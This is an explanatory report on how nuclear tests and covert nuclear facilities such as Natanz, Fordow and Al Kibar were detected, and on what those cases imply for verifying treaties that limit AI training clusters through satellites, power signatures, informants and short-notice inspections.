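| Infrasound | 60 | Very low sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles in the air, and at 40 stations radioactive gases |

An explosion sends two main kinds of wave through rock. P waves compress the rock and travel at about 6 km per second near the surface, while S waves shake it sideways and travel at about 3.5. A nearby station that records both can calculate its range from the explosion:

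d = τ / (1/v_S − 1/v_P)

Here τ is the delay between the two waves, and v_S and v_P are their speeds. Each second of delay adds about 8.4 km to the range, so analysts can calculate the distance from the station without knowing when the explosion happened.

Explosions produce weak S waves, so for distant tests analysts rely mainly on the first P wave to reach each station. It arrives at

tᵢ = t₀ + T(dᵢ, h)

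where t₀ is the time of the explosion, h its depth, dᵢ its distance from station i and T the travel time. The unknowns are latitude, longitude, depth and time, so analysts need at least four arrivals. With more, they use least squares.

P waves follow curved paths through the Earth. Seismologists have compiled tables of travel times measured from many thousands of earthquakes, so the calculation accounts for the curve. Local differences in the rock can still make a wave arrive a second or so early or late.

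### The North Korean test of September 2017

At 03:30 UTC on 3 September 2017, North Korea set off its sixth and largest nuclear explosion. CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017) reports that 36 seismic stations contributed to the first automatic detection. The initial estimate put the explosion at latitude 41.3 and longitude 129.1, in the area of the country's known test site (CTBTO (2017)).

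Two days later, analysts had checked the data by hand and added more stations, bringing the total to 131 seismic, two hydroacoustic and one infrasound station. The error ellipse had shrunk to 109 square kilometres, or about 6.7 km either way. The treaty would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres, so the location estimate was easily precise enough to send them.

The US Geological Survey used its own selection of stations and placed the explosion at 41.332° north, 129.030° east, with an uncertainty of 1.4 km (*M 6.3 Nuclear Explosion*, 2017). This is about 7 km from the CTBTO's first estimate, partly because the CTBTO rounded its figures to a tenth of a degree.

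The survey's calculation used 361 wave arrivals, which typically differed from the predicted times by 0.83 seconds. A wave travelling at 8 km per second covers 6.6 km in that time, so no single arrival could have given such a precise position. The stations also surrounded the explosion. The widest gap between neighbouring stations, as seen from the explosion, was only 10 degrees, although the nearest station was 368 km away. Searchers listening for a cluster from one side of a border would have a much wider gap.

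Even so, 109 square kilometres is a large area to search for one building. It would contain about 545 large buildings in a region with five per square kilometre. Analysts had an easier task at the test site, where they only had to match the position to a mountain where North Korea had already exploded several bombs.

By the CTBTO's standard, locating an explosion is not enough to identify it as nuclear; stations must also detect radioactivity from it. About 55 days after North Korea's 2013 test, they detected radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from underground explosions. They never found any after the 2017 test, but governments had little doubt that it was nuclear, because North Korea announced it and the seismic waves looked like those of an explosion rather than an earthquake. Analysts also distinguished a second, much weaker event eight and a half minutes later, which was probably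 the collapse of the underground cavity.

The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, according to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. This is good evidence that it can detect explosions of that size, but weaker evidence that it can detect very small or deliberately muffled ones.

### India's surprise in 1998

India's 1998 tests show that detecting an explosion is different from noticing the preparations for it. In late 1995, American satellites photographed work at India's Pokhran test site. The US ambassador confronted Indian officials with the evidence, and India did not test then. But the officials also learned what the analysts had noticed.

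When India prepared again for a nuclear test in 1998, its engineers worked largely at night. They could predict when the satellites would pass, and returned equipment to its usual place beforehand. India's announcement of three simultaneous explosions on 11 May surprised the US government. Seismic stations around the world had recorded the blast within minutes.

The satellites could see the site, and analysts already knew where it was. A review led by David Jeremiah, a retired American admiral, partly blamed the assumption that India's new government would not act on its nuclear promises. In probability-map terms, analysts started with too low a probability and did not look closely enough to correct it.

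India announced two more explosions on 13 May, with a combined yield below one kiloton, but foreign seismologists found no trace of them.

### Natanz: a disputed first clue

Natanz is a uranium enrichment site in central Iran. Its centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium used in reactor fuel and, at much higher concentrations, in bombs. Iran put the most sensitive parts of the site underground. Natanz came to public attention on 14 August 2002, when the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, held a press conference in Washington, which it described in *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002).

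The Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update* (2003) reports that the exile group said Iran had disguised Natanz as a project to stop the spread of deserts and ran it through a front company. The group correctly identified Natanz as an undeclared nuclear site but wrongly said it was for making reactor fuel. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* says only that some of the group's information proved accurate.

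The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), an American research group, used the exiles' information to find Natanz and buy commercial satellite images of it. In December 2002, it judged from the buildings and other sources that the site was unlikely to be a fuel factory and that the most likely kind of enrichment plant was a centrifuge plant (ISIS, 2002). The images helped correct the exiles' account of what the site was for, but only after the exiles had said where to look.

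The exiles may not have been the first to discover the Natanz plant. *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), by the nonproliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis, cites a report that American analysts had suspected an enrichment plant there for about a year, based on spy satellite images and purchasing records. Around mid-2002, the United States reportedly gave the site's coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. Lewis thinks somebody then leaked the information to the exiles.

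He also points to Urs Tinner, a member of the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American intelligence had reportedly recruited Tinner to identify the network's customers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* gives another version, in which Israeli intelligence passed the evidence to the exiles. These accounts could all be partly true, but none makes clear whether images or a human source came first.

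Official confirmation took longer. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) says the agency's head asked Iran about Natanz in September 2002 but did not visit until 21 February 2003. Iran then declared two plants there, a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial one for more than 50,000. The rules Iran had then accepted did not require it to provide design details until 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

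### Fordow: a known tunnel with an unknown purpose

After Natanz, American agencies expected Iran to build a second secret plant. Fox News' *U.S. Officials Found Clues Revealing Iran Nuclear Site* reports that they found one inside a mountain near Qom, using several kinds of intelligence. Spy satellites showed clear signs of digging, but officials have not said what first drew attention to the mountain.

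Seeing tunnels at Fordow, in Iran, was not enough to identify the site as a uranium enrichment plant. Global Issues' *NIE Reveals Qom Facility Followed 2007 Bush Threats* (2009) reports that Fordow was one of many tunnel sites the United States watched constantly. An unnamed source told its reporter that a secret US intelligence assessment in 2007 mentioned no evidence of a second enrichment plant. The Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed* reports that officials said they had known of the site for several years but became highly confident of its purpose only in 2009. One British official compared the wait to staking out a building (Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*).

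According to American talking points published by the Institute for Science and International Security, Fordow was meant to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, and only the most senior officials of Iran's atomic energy organisation knew about it. The talking points also cited intelligence that Iran was installing infrastructure for centrifuges earlier in 2009, but did not explain how the United States had learned this.

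Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, and the United States, Britain and France revealed it publicly four days later. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009) says inspectors visited a month afterwards and found construction at an advanced stage. The work had begun between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006, so the site had existed for at least five years.

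Iran's reason for writing that letter is disputed. American officials said Iran wrote it because it had learned its secret was out. Global Issues' *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (2009) argues that this account rests on a single briefing and leaves important questions unanswered. The speakers in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check how they knew.

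### Al Kibar: photographs from inside

Syria built a reactor in a plain, box-shaped building near the Euphrates. American officials later said they had noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. Photographs taken inside showed parts of a reactor. Israel reportedly copied them from a Syrian official's computer, but press accounts differ on where and when, and Israel has not published a full account.

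Israel bombed the building in September 2007, before the reactor had started. A working reactor would have released megawatts of heat into the river, and satellites might have detected that heat. Western governments shared their evidence with the IAEA only after the attack. By the time inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building, but samples from the site contained particles of processed uranium.

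Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes another clue. Syria's atomic energy agency had bought large amounts of barite, a dense mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital treatment rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid. Deliveries stopped after the bombing. In 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

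### Why tests are easier to locate than plants

An explosion has a definite start, so stations can compare when its signal arrives. A plant runs continuously, so it produces no such signal to time. A cluster drawing 100 megawatts releases as much energy every 12 hours as a one-kiloton explosion, but as a steady flow of heat that stays mostly near the site. Drawing more power would make the cluster warmer but still give stations no arrival times to compare.

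Nuclear tests also fit the premise about sources better than hidden plants do. Earthquakes and mining blasts are common, but they seldom happen at nearly the same place and time as a test, and their waves usually look different. By contrast, the enrichment plant at Fordow was in one of many tunnels, all of which were there all the time.

Baker's review suggests that searches for hidden nuclear plants depend heavily on information from people and intelligence agencies. He identifies four states where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency's routine methods did not start any of these investigations. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main or only reason for those in Iran, North Korea and Syria. In Iraq, inspectors had special powers after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

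Those tips could themselves have come from satellites, intercepted messages, purchasing records or spies, so the count does not show which method works best. It also cannot be used to calculate a detection rate, because it leaves out any facilities that were never found.

### How a training cluster compares

A centrifuge plant uses little power. At a generous 100 watts per machine, the 3,000 centrifuges planned at Fordow would draw 300 kilowatts, and the 50,000 planned at Natanz would draw 5 megawatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 600 times as much as the Fordow centrifuges would and 36 times as much as those at Natanz.

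| | Underground test | Centrifuge plant like Fordow | Cluster of 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy released | Often several kilotons, almost at once | About 0.3 MW, continuously | 180–210 MW, continuously |
| Innocent sources of similar signals | Earthquakes, mining blasts | Other tunnels and workshops | Ordinary data centers, cryptocurrency mines, smelters |
| Physical trace | Radioactive gas, if it escapes | Uranium particles | None unique to AI |
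| What an undeclared one suggests | A banned explosion | Probably a weapons programme | A breach of a treaty, if one requires declaration |

The cluster uses more power than a centrifuge plant, so it is easier to find through its heat, cooling equipment or electricity records. But searchers do not seem to have found any of the three nuclear sites that way, so those cases are little help in judging how well these methods would work for AI. A cluster of 150 H100s would use about as much power as Fordow, and satellites would be no more likely to recognise it by its heat than they would Fordow.

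An AI training cluster also has far more civilian look-alikes than a nuclear facility does. Baker notes that states generally have no peaceful reason to keep a nuclear facility undeclared, so proof that an undeclared one exists is strong evidence of wrongdoing. But a company might fail to register a data center through carelessness, and an ordinary data center may not need to be registered.

An AI cluster leaves no tell-tale material, which matters most when its operator has time to clean up. In February 2003, the IAEA asked to inspect and sample the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, where Iran admitted it had made centrifuge parts. Iran at first refused, then gave access to part of the workshop in March and all of it in May. Iran said it had never used nuclear material there, but when inspectors took samples that August, they found particles of enriched uranium, even though Iran had renovated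 the premises.

AI chips would leave no such particles behind if an operator removed them from a building. Empty racks, heavy power cables and oversized cooling pipes would show that a data center had been there, but not necessarily which chips it held. While the chips remain, an inspector can identify them by sight and check their serial numbers, which is simpler than analysing dust.

Baker considers the chip supply chain more concentrated than uranium sources and processing facilities, which should make chips easier to track. But tracking through suppliers can be slow. In 1991 Iran imported 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds without telling the IAEA. The supplier confirmed the transfer only after repeated enquiries, and Iran acknowledged it in 2003. Supplier records can expose an undeclared stock, but a cluster could finish many training runs before a slow supplier answers.

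### Informants in AI verification proposals

AI verification researchers draw on this record but differ on how much to expect from satellites. Wasil and colleagues call infrared images "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public documents as less robust supplements to their six main layers of verification. The nuclear cases fit the second view better, because images often showed construction without showing what was being built. But these cases are not a direct test, because an undisguised 100-megawatt cluster has much more distinctive cooling equipment than a centrifuge plant.

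Wasil and colleagues propose secure channels, legal protection and payment to encourage insiders to come forward. They cite the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three whistleblowers shared $83 million from a case that the bank Merrill Lynch settled for $415 million.

This precedent applies less well when the state is hiding the cluster. The Merrill Lynch informants lived under a government that wanted their information. An engineer at a secret state project might face prison, so a reward would be worth little without a way out of the country. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that a government could stop staff from contacting a verifier. They suggest regular in-person interviews, so that talking to an inspector does not by itself identify anyone as an informant.

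People in the supply chain may be easier to reach than those at the site. Tinner reportedly knew who was buying centrifuge technology because his network sold it. A chip broker or a cooling contractor might similarly know who bought equipment for a hidden cluster, and sometimes where it was delivered.

Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programs as relatively simple and ready to use, but say it is unclear how effective they are. They note that evidence from national intelligence is harder for other countries to verify. An agency may expose an informant or an intercepted communication if it publishes its proof, but withholding the proof risks a dispute like the one over Fordow.

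### Inspections of suspect sites

An inspection can turn a secret tip into evidence that other states accept. Baker explains that inspections under the IAEA's original agreements concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. After discovering how close Iraq had come to building a bomb, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location in a state that accepts it, with some exceptions. Baker knows of no state that built a secret enrichment plant or similar facility while the protocol was in force there. The system is therefore nearly untested against that violation, though it may have deterred some attempts.

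Baker outlines a similar sequence for AI, as an illustration rather than a recommendation. Satellites and purchases of data center equipment would point to suspect sites, an example of cueing, and inspectors would then visit at short notice. The inspectors would need ways to examine AI chips without exposing the models or data on them.

The length of notice before an inspection matters more for small clusters. If each server holds eight H100s and weighs 130 kilograms, a cluster of 100,000 chips has 12,500 servers weighing about 1,600 tonnes. An operator could hardly remove them in the 24 hours' notice that the Additional Protocol normally allows. A cluster of 1,000 chips has 125 servers weighing about 16 tonnes, which would fit on one or two lorries. The draft treaty's limit of 16 chips is two servers, which two people could load into a van before inspectors arrived.
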